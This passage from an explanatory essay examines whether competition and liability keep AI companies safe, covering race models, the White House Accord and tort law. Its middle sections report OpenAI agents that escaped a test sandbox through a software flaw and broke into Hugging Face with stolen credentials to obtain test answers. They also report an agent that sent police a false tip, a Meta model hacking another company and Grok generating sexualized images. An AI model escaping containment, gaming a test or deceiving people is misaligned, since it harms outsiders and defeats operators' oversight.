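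If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would still help, lowering the risk to 3.8%, but the prize would matter less. The prize accounts for 20% to 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule in this milder case, compared with 39% to 91% in the main case, depending on the order in which Gan removes the two causes.

Adding labs makes the race more dangerous, raising the chance of catastrophe from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. A second seller was usually an improvement for someone choosing between AI models with different biases, but in a race, each additional lab is another rival that might finish first.

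The most important omission for the market argument is customer revenue. Gan's labs care about what they will own at the end of the takeoff, and they earn nothing from customers before then. In the racing case with 25% of computing power for safety, they put the other 75% into research and leave none for customers. No real company could do that for long. Chips that are training the next model can't serve paying customers, so a company with strong demand for its current product has a reason to slow its research. But customers also pay more for better models, and their money buys more chips. Which effect is larger will probably vary between companies and can't be determined from Gan's model.

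### If every lab published its findings

According to Gan, open source could slow the race in an idealized case where every lab publishes its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would have reason to hurry for the prize. Each lab's discoveries would also speed up all the others, so a lab deciding whether to pursue a discovery would consider all the danger that would result. Gan proves that the labs' combined research would then settle at the same pace as under a common rule.

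Real open-source releases differ from Gan's model. A company usually publishes an AI model some time after building it and keeps part of its research private, which preserves a head start. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too. The result is useful mainly because it identifies secrecy as one of the things that make racing worthwhile.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

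If one lab in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. The lab that cut its research would also lose most of its chance at the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful that one company can lead by example. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, when one lab slows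 down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, but speed up if it is small.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them toward speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk.

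These results offer one explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A company could sincerely want a slower race but not want to be the only one slowing down.

Economists disagree about whether a bigger catastrophe would make companies more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Suppose that the first company to deploy a powerful AI gains 100 if it works, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost every company 1,000. A company that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it can expect −200, so it is better off by 80 if it goes first. If the disaster cost 10,000, the company could expect −1,920 by going first and −2,000 by waiting, which is still a difference of 80. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision because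 the company bears the same expected loss from it whichever company deploys first.

This reasoning assumes the rival will go ahead. If both companies waited, each would get zero, which is much better than −120. So the case for waiting depends largely on whether one company's restraint can bring about the other's.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research and institutions improve steadily in the background. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and neither takes anyone else's losses into account.

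Suppose that developing at full speed would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety improves at half that speed. Slowing down to match safety would then reduce their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If racing ahead brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both are better off holding back together. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, which means that at least one company would gain by changing course. In between, either behavior can sustain itself, and the companies will race if they expect a race.

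In this model, a company can hold back without relying on its rival's goodwill, because pulling ahead would make the rival race to catch up, and both may end up in more danger with no lasting lead. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that companies can restrain themselves without government. But customers play no part in this restraint. They pay more for a more capable product and don't respond to safety at all, so the companies hold back for fear of losing their own business in a disaster.

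Secrecy weakens that restraint. If a company can improve its models secretly, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies' internal capabilities should be more transparent. Armstrong and his coauthors reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because teams in their model choose only once. A team that knows its rival is close has a reason to gamble, and nobody can use that knowledge to reward restraint. AI companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption, though a race that ended in one sudden breakthrough would be closer to Armstrong's model.

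### People and AI models in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a large prize but risked losing everything, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

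Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter after both players had played safe (p = 0.048). The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out players' opening choices (p = 0.113).

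Since the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. Reckless players could also ruin only themselves, so the experiment can't test whether people neglect harm to others, which is central to Gan's argument. Its results do fit the idea that restraint is contagious, since players tended to respond to safe choices with safe choices of their own.

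Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Their strategies also differed. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, reacted mostly to its opponent's last move, while GPT-5-nano reacted more to the distance between the players.

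In larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was in last place (33%) than when it was leading (20%). But when the researchers described its company's executive as someone who likes risk, it took more risks in the lead. That a line of description could reverse the pattern is a good reason not to treat these results as forecasts of how AI would run a lab. A small open-weight model that Pham and colleagues tested in more detail could recite the rules almost perfectly, but it correctly worked out the new state of the game after a move only 22% of the time.

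### Promises under pressure

Companies' safety policies provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

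Here a company wrote the logic of the race models into its own rules. That logic may be correct, but it means that a promise many people had taken as a fixed limit depended on what rivals did. The change came in the same month as the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's share of business customers kept rising afterward. If any buyers objected, they were too few to affect the figures noticeably.

OpenAI reportedly paused training in August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A pause in training is stronger evidence of restraint than a late product, because it slows research. Most of OpenAI's business customers had stayed after the break-in, so it probably didn't pause for fear of losing them. A pause's effect depends on its length and on who joins in. By Gan's formula, a one-month pause in capability research at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe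 from 75% to about 72% if all three labs took part, or to about 74% if only one did.

### The September debate

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" by getting AI companies to compete on safety. This idea, on which he built the company, is close to the market argument, but he now thinks it is not enough. He writes that progress has become so fast since the summer that companies must slow the improvement of their models to let work on preventing harm keep up. He also warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

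The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of some of the largest AI companies supported the call within two days. Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among the supporters, along with more than 1,300 computer scientists who signed an open letter. The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Huang and Zuckerberg replied that each company could look after safety at its own pace.

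Some critics suspected that a slowdown would mainly protect the companies already in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. It questions whether the industry should police itself at all. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that freezes everyone's position suits the leader best, but the leader's self-interest doesn't make the danger less real. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company in front is the one with reason to stop and wait.

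In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken toward them. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so nobody should treat the odds as fixed.

### The White House Accord

The US government chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

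Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding". The accord sets no penalties, though its text allows that legislation may make sense later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

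Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg disagreed in public about a slowdown two weeks before their companies signed the accord. All three companies could sign because the accord doesn't cover how fast anyone may develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. It could make the race safer, though. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, slightly more than one lab could achieve by almost stopping its research. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but labs would respond by going faster, and it would end up at 66%. Gan doesn't estimate whether the audits will work. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so customers may learn little from them.

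A binding limit on speed would also raise a legal problem, because agreements between rivals to hold back are generally suspect under competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A shared limit on research is easier to defend than an agreement on prices, but companies that wanted to slow down together would probably need government permission.

### Companies that delay on their own

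Defenders of the market argument can reply that companies do hold back unsafe products without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Meta delayed Muse, and OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after it finished training the model in August 2022. GPT-4 was a great success when it was released. These delays are hard to explain if caution always puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

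The race models allow for such cases. A racing lab in Gan's model accepts a month's delay if it reduces the hazard by more than 8.3%, so it would stop to repair a fault that was likely to cause a disaster soon. It would refuse a month's delay that reduced the hazard by only 2% or 3%, though the labs would accept it if they decided jointly. Huang advises a company to pause when it finds its product unsafe, which covers obvious faults but is less helpful when engineers have found nothing wrong and want another three months to look.

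Delay also hurts some companies more than others. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and still has far more users than Anthropic. Releasing Claude earlier might not have changed that, but a cautious manager would remember the example.

Most of the known delays were also to product releases. While OpenAI tested GPT-4 and Meta worked on Muse, both companies could continue the research behind their next models. Delaying a release protects customers from a faulty product, and they can reward the company for it. Slowing research gives safety work time to catch up, but it may leave customers with a weaker product next year and unable to see what they gained.

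Delaying a release for safety can make it harder for competing companies to hold back together. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, mutual restraint gets harder as the gap grows between what a company has built and what it has released, because rivals can't respond to progress they can't see. A lab might keep its best model from the public for a year for good safety reasons while using it to speed up its own research. Unless it told outsiders what the model could do, its rivals would have to guess how far ahead it was, and some would speed up as a precaution.

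## Harm to people who are not customers, and what liability changes

A lab can harm the public with a model it never releases. Strangers can also be harmed when a customer's agent works as intended. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If he didn't mind the method, the agent was directly aligned with him, and the externality fell on the person who lost the place.

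When an agent harms someone who isn't a customer, the company doesn't lose that person's business, because they have no subscription to cancel. If the company has a billion users, some of the bystanders its agent harms will also be customers, but even they can't punish it in proportion to the harm. Suppose an agent's mistake costs a bystander $20,000, and the bystander pays the same company $20 a month. Canceling would reduce the company's revenue by $240 a year, the same amount it would lose if the customer canceled for any other reason.

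Other customers may leave on principle, as some ChatGPT users did over the Pentagon deal, but only if they hear about the harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, but it had not given the models direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that let them install software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws. The agents also failed OpenAI, their operator, because the stolen answers made the test useless.

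Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the attack took place on July 9–13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

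According to KQED, Hugging Face's own staff found and stopped the attack, and OpenAI got in touch only days later. They first tried to use Anthropic's models for the defense, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. They then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

OpenAI's business customers mostly stayed, so the main consequences were legal and political. OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" and said in August that it would slow model development. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), and California sued on November 16.

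In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This complaint is about an externality, and a state brought it because no customer had a reason to.

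Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance and order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. If so, customers who wanted to punish OpenAI would have struggled to find a leading company without the same problem.

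### Meta's unnamed victim

Much less is public about a break-in by a Meta model. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, August 11, 2026) reported that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. The article doesn't identify the victim of Meta's model, describe the damage or mention any penalty. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

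Meta released Muse a few weeks later. Someone choosing an agent in September could hardly have taken into account an incident with no named victim and no known cost. Meta may have compensated the victim privately. If so, the threat of a lawsuit could have worked without the public noticing, but customers would have learned nothing from the payment.

### Grok and the users who wanted the harm

OpenAI and Meta had no use for agents that broke into other companies, but many users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wanted its harmful behavior. Starting in late December 2025, people on Musk's social network X replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images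 in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Users got the pictures they asked for within moments, and the people in those pictures were harmed. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* raises this problem for Zuckerberg's definition of alignment by asking what happens if people value bullying and harassment. Zuckerberg allows for legal and safety limits on what an agent will do for its user. But if a company's customers dislike refusals, those limits have to come from something other than customer demand.

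On January 9, X restricted Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also gave people a reason to subscribe. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Public outrage probably contributed, but the change followed government action, and there is little sign that xAI was losing customers. xAI had announced $20 billion in new funding on January 6, although investors may have agreed to it before the scandal.

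In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report, according to Axios. Both provisions deal with images that already exist, so they give the maker of an image tool only an indirect reason to stop people from creating them.

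### What a lawsuit adds to the calculation

Liability, the second of Zuckerberg's two incentives, can make a company consider the losses of people who aren't its customers. Suppose a company could spend $20 million on a safeguard that removes a 10% chance of an accident costing outsiders $1 billion. On average, it would prevent $100 million of harm, five times its cost. The company's decision depends on how much of that harm it would have to pay for.

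| What the company must pay after an accident | Expected payment without the safeguard | Cost of the safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $20 million | Skip it |
| All of the harm | $100 million | $20 million | Buy it |
| All of the harm, but it has only $150 million | $15 million | $20 million | Skip it |

An accident would bankrupt the company in the bottom row, which can't lose more than its $150 million in assets. A 10% chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $15 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The company would buy the safeguard only if it had at least $200 million in assets.

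In symbols, the company buys a safeguard that costs c if

c ≤ p × w × min(H, A).

p is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of an accident, w is the chance that the victims sue and win, H is the harm, and A is what the company can pay. The table assumes w is 1. A rich company in the same position would buy the safeguard as long as victims sued and won at least one time in five.

Bankruptcy is a real possibility for smaller AI companies. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that Character.AI, which has faced lawsuits over harm to minors, filed for bankruptcy in October. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them.

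This limit affects a company as rich as Meta only for the very largest harms. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster, preventing $5 billion of harm on average. A company with $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so the safeguard would save it only $0.5 billion on average, and the company would not buy it. After a bad enough disaster, there might also be no functioning court to hear the case. Liability is therefore weakest against the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most.

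### Negligence and strict liability

The legal rule also affects what a company pays. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, as Lawfare explains, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took all due care. Kahn notes that in many places, a tiger's owner must pay if the tiger hurts someone, however carefully the owner kept it.

Both rules should get the company in the example to buy its safeguard. The US judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. The safeguard costs 20 and would prevent an average harm of 100, so a company that skipped it would be negligent and would have to pay.

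Negligence and strict liability differ over faults that nobody has found. Suppose a 3% chance of the same accident remains after the company installs the safeguard. Three more months of testing would remove that risk for $10 million and prevent an average of $30 million in harm. A court is unlikely to blame the company for missing a fault that no expert knew about, so under negligence the company has little legal reason to keep looking. Under strict liability, it would avoid an average of $30 million in damages by spending $10 million. Strict liability also charges a company for the extra danger of running more tests or moving faster, even if it conducts each test carefully.

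Negligence depends on what courts consider reasonable, and for AI that is still unclear. According to Lawfare, courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. If the companies that signed the White House Accord agree on safety standards, they will therefore influence the test that courts apply to them. Demanding standards could raise the standard of care, but weak ones could protect careless companies.

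US courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026), law professor Deven Desai argues that some AI probably qualifies. He cites an 1868 British case, which held that someone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The comparison suits a model that breaks out of a test environment, but it suits the gym-booking agent less well because millions of people now use AI agents, and an activity in common use usually doesn't count as abnormally dangerous.

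Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. He thinks negligence can still push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

### Proving who caused the harm

Under either rule, victims must connect their loss to the company. If the couple's agent overstates their income on a loan application, the lender has to discover that the figure is false and then establish whether the couple or the agent made it up. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who pays in such cases, because both the developer and the user influence what a model does. With an open model, the cloud company that hosts it and the business that adapted it may also share the blame.

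Victims may not even know that an AI was involved. One of Anthropic's internal agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Kahn reports that the company told the police only months later. The police had treated the tip as spam. If they had questioned an innocent person because of it, that person would not have known whom to sue. The White House responded by ordering AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, which would make liability work better.

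Courts can lighten the burden of proof. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's software. A similar inference seems fair when a company's AI agents escape from a test and break into another business. Starting in December, new EU rules will also make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

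*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting Google's defense that users can check the answers themselves. The argument that market competition keeps AI friendly also relies on users checking the answers.

Lawsuits are also slow. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls telling the US Senate in 2023 that lawsuits can take a decade or more. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would treat a $1,000 million payment due in ten years as $349 million today. In the earlier example, its expected payment would fall from $100 million to $35 million. If victims also won only half the time, it would fall to $17 million, and the company would skip the safeguard.

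With δ at 0.5, as in the race example, the expected payment would be only about $100,000 even if victims always won. Courts can add interest to make up for delay, but interest won't deter a company that expects the race to be over before it has to pay.

### Harms too small or too large to sue over

Some harms are large in total but tiny for each victim. If AI agents waste $3 worth of time for each of ten million people, the harm comes to $30 million, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $3. Class actions help by combining many people's claims, and attorneys general help by suing on the public's behalf. But if thousands of businesses spend more on security because an AI agent might attack them, it is hard to say which AI company owes them what. Other harms, such as rising political polarization, may give nobody a legal claim.

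At the other extreme, some harms are larger than the company can pay for. An essay in Noema argues that past that point, the company has no further financial reason to limit the harm. It proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's actual loss, for accidents that could easily have turned into catastrophes.

This could change the decision of the company with $150 million. Suppose that going without the safeguard also brings a 20% chance of a near miss that costs outsiders $5 million. Ordinary damages for the near miss would raise the company's expected payment from $15 million to $16 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. If a court added $45 million in punitive damages, the expected payment would be $25 million, and the company would buy the safeguard.

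The Hugging Face break-in may be a candidate for such damages. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation, so the damage could have been worse. But a jury would have to put a dollar figure on damage that never happened. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual harm, and the award in the example is nine times.

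Compulsory insurance is another remedy. If the law required the company to insure the full $1,000 million, an insurer would charge at least $100 million without the safeguard and much less with it, so the company would buy the safeguard. But this works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place and works. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, and the company saves $20 million by not buying it. An insurer can judge this better than a customer can, because it has experts and can demand an inspection. Still, some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI from their business liability policies.

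The largest disasters would bankrupt insurers too. US nuclear law therefore requires plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after an accident, but caps their total liability. A similar arrangement for AI would ensure some compensation, but the public would bear any harm above the cap.

### The case for strict liability in 2026

Strict liability gained support in 2026 as AI companies reported more accidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would apply it to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would pay for any catastrophe their models caused. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

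The institute's main argument is that victims can't prove negligence when a few labs keep their design, training and safety decisions secret. It also objects that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses, which can't test or repair the underlying model. The bill would void those contracts and bar developers from defending themselves by claiming that their model acted on its own.

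These thresholds would probably exclude all three cases above. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and seems to have done far less than $1 billion of damage, and the Grok images humiliated people but did not kill them or destroy property. People could still bring ordinary claims, because the bill leaves existing law in place.

Proposals in Congress come closer to covering these cases. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI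 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Legislatures can also remove liability. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would exempt developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and that experts thought it unlikely to pass. The Future of Life Institute proposes nearly the same thresholds, but it wants the strictest rule to apply above them, whereas the Illinois bill would apply the most lenient.

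OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. The bill would have required developers to publish a safety plan, but it had no means of enforcing this. Zuckerberg's argument depends on companies fearing large damages, and OpenAI, one of Meta's main rivals, was trying to limit those damages for the worst accidents.

### Objections, and the problem of open models

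One objection to liability is that it punishes companies for honesty. Bonta uses OpenAI's own admissions against it, and Desai expects the risks Anthropic listed in its stock market filing to help plaintiffs. A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes them gives its opponents evidence. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an alternative in which companies get immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. That could produce better information, but victims would lose their claims, so the audits would have to prevent a lot of harm to make up for that loss.

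Liability could also slow useful work. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* credits software with much of America's growth over two decades and warns that liability could bring this to "a dramatic halt". A rule limited to catastrophes and a handful of companies carries less of this risk than a rule for all software. But even a narrow rule can discourage useful work, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes rarely collects all the benefits it creates.

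Strict liability can deter developers from releasing models that would benefit society, and this problem is most serious for open models. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million from releasing a model for anyone to download, users would gain another $300 million, and the expected harm is $50 million. Releasing it would leave society $260 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $40 million, so it would keep the model private. After releasing an open model, a developer also can't recall it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's bill would nonetheless hold the developer responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

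Supporters can reply that developers shouldn't release a model that might kill hundreds of people if they can't control it. The bill's high threshold would also exempt smaller open models. But open models have defensive uses that closed ones may not cover, as Hugging Face discovered when Anthropic's models refused to help. A US court might also struggle to make a Chinese developer such as Z.ai pay damages. Strict liability could then discourage American developers from releasing open models while foreign ones remained available to everyone, including attackers.

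Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for harm that other companies' agents cause may prefer to build the agents itself so that it can control them. Customers would then have fewer sellers to choose from, which would weaken the competition that the market argument depends on.

### How much liability repairs

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who has worked with state legislators on AI liability, focuses more on harm to third parties than on how AI companies treat their customers, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. That suggests a sensible arrangement in which companies would treat customers well for fear of losing them, and everyone else well for fear of lawsuits. This is the most favorable reading of Zuckerberg's two incentives.

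The share of outsiders' losses that a company expects to pay roughly measures how well liability works. If a lender can show that an agent invented a borrower's income, and would win three such cases in four against a solvent company, the company expects to pay 75% of the loss rather than none of it, which is often enough to justify a cheap safeguard. For losses of $3 each, the share is close to zero unless someone brings a class action. For the $5 trillion disaster, a company with $500 billion expects to pay at most 10%, and less if its lawyers can cast doubt on the cause.

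Better law could raise these shares. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability could substantially reduce the danger from AI, but that current US law requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages too much. Weil wants legislators or courts to change both. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

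Liability adds law to the market, since courts decide what counts as reasonable care and legislatures decide who can sue and for how much. Someone who relies on liability to protect people who are not customers therefore no longer claims that competition for customers is enough. They can still oppose safety regulation by arguing that judges will do better after an accident than regulators would before it. Marcus replies that aviation has both liability and regulation. An airline that skips an inspection risks a lawsuit if the plane crashes, but a regulator can also keep the plane on the ground.

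## When people are no longer the main buyers

Airlines look after passengers partly because passengers buy tickets, just as regulators protect them partly because they vote. In many visions of the long run, AI does most of the work, and people may have less to spend. Companies would then have reason to please people only as far as people could pay and companies needed their money.

Today companies need people as workers, savers and customers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automation earns enough to finance its own expansion and companies no longer need workers' savings. The market argument depends on people only as customers, but most customers pay out of their wages.

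Companies might automate the jobs that pay those wages even if all of them lost sales as a result. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why. Suppose ten companies sell to one another's workers, and one company replaces a worker who earns and spends $40,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000. It saves $30,000, but its own sales drop by only $4,000 because the lost spending is spread across all ten companies. If all ten do the same, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales. With N companies, each bears only 1/N of the sales lost when it replaces its own workers. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each company also hopes to take market share from the others, and they can't all succeed.

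The example assumes that no one spends the savings. If shareholders spent the $30,000 on the ten companies' products, the companies would recover most of their lost sales. But shareholders might buy other things, and companies would then produce more of what shareholders want and less of what workers wanted.

### Who wins the auction

Zuckerberg's essay gives a small example of how such a market would treat people. Anyone who wants more computing power than Meta's free service provides would bid for it in an auction, which Meta promises will direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". Suppose a household bids $50 for an hour of computing to investigate a child's unexplained illness, and a firm bids $500 for the same hour to improve its advertising. The firm wins, regardless of how much each would gain in wellbeing. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*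 and Tech Policy Press both object that an auction measures willingness and ability to pay.

The problem also arises between households. If an extra dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, a family earning $30,000 that bids $50 for the hour wants it as much as a family earning $300,000 that bids $500.

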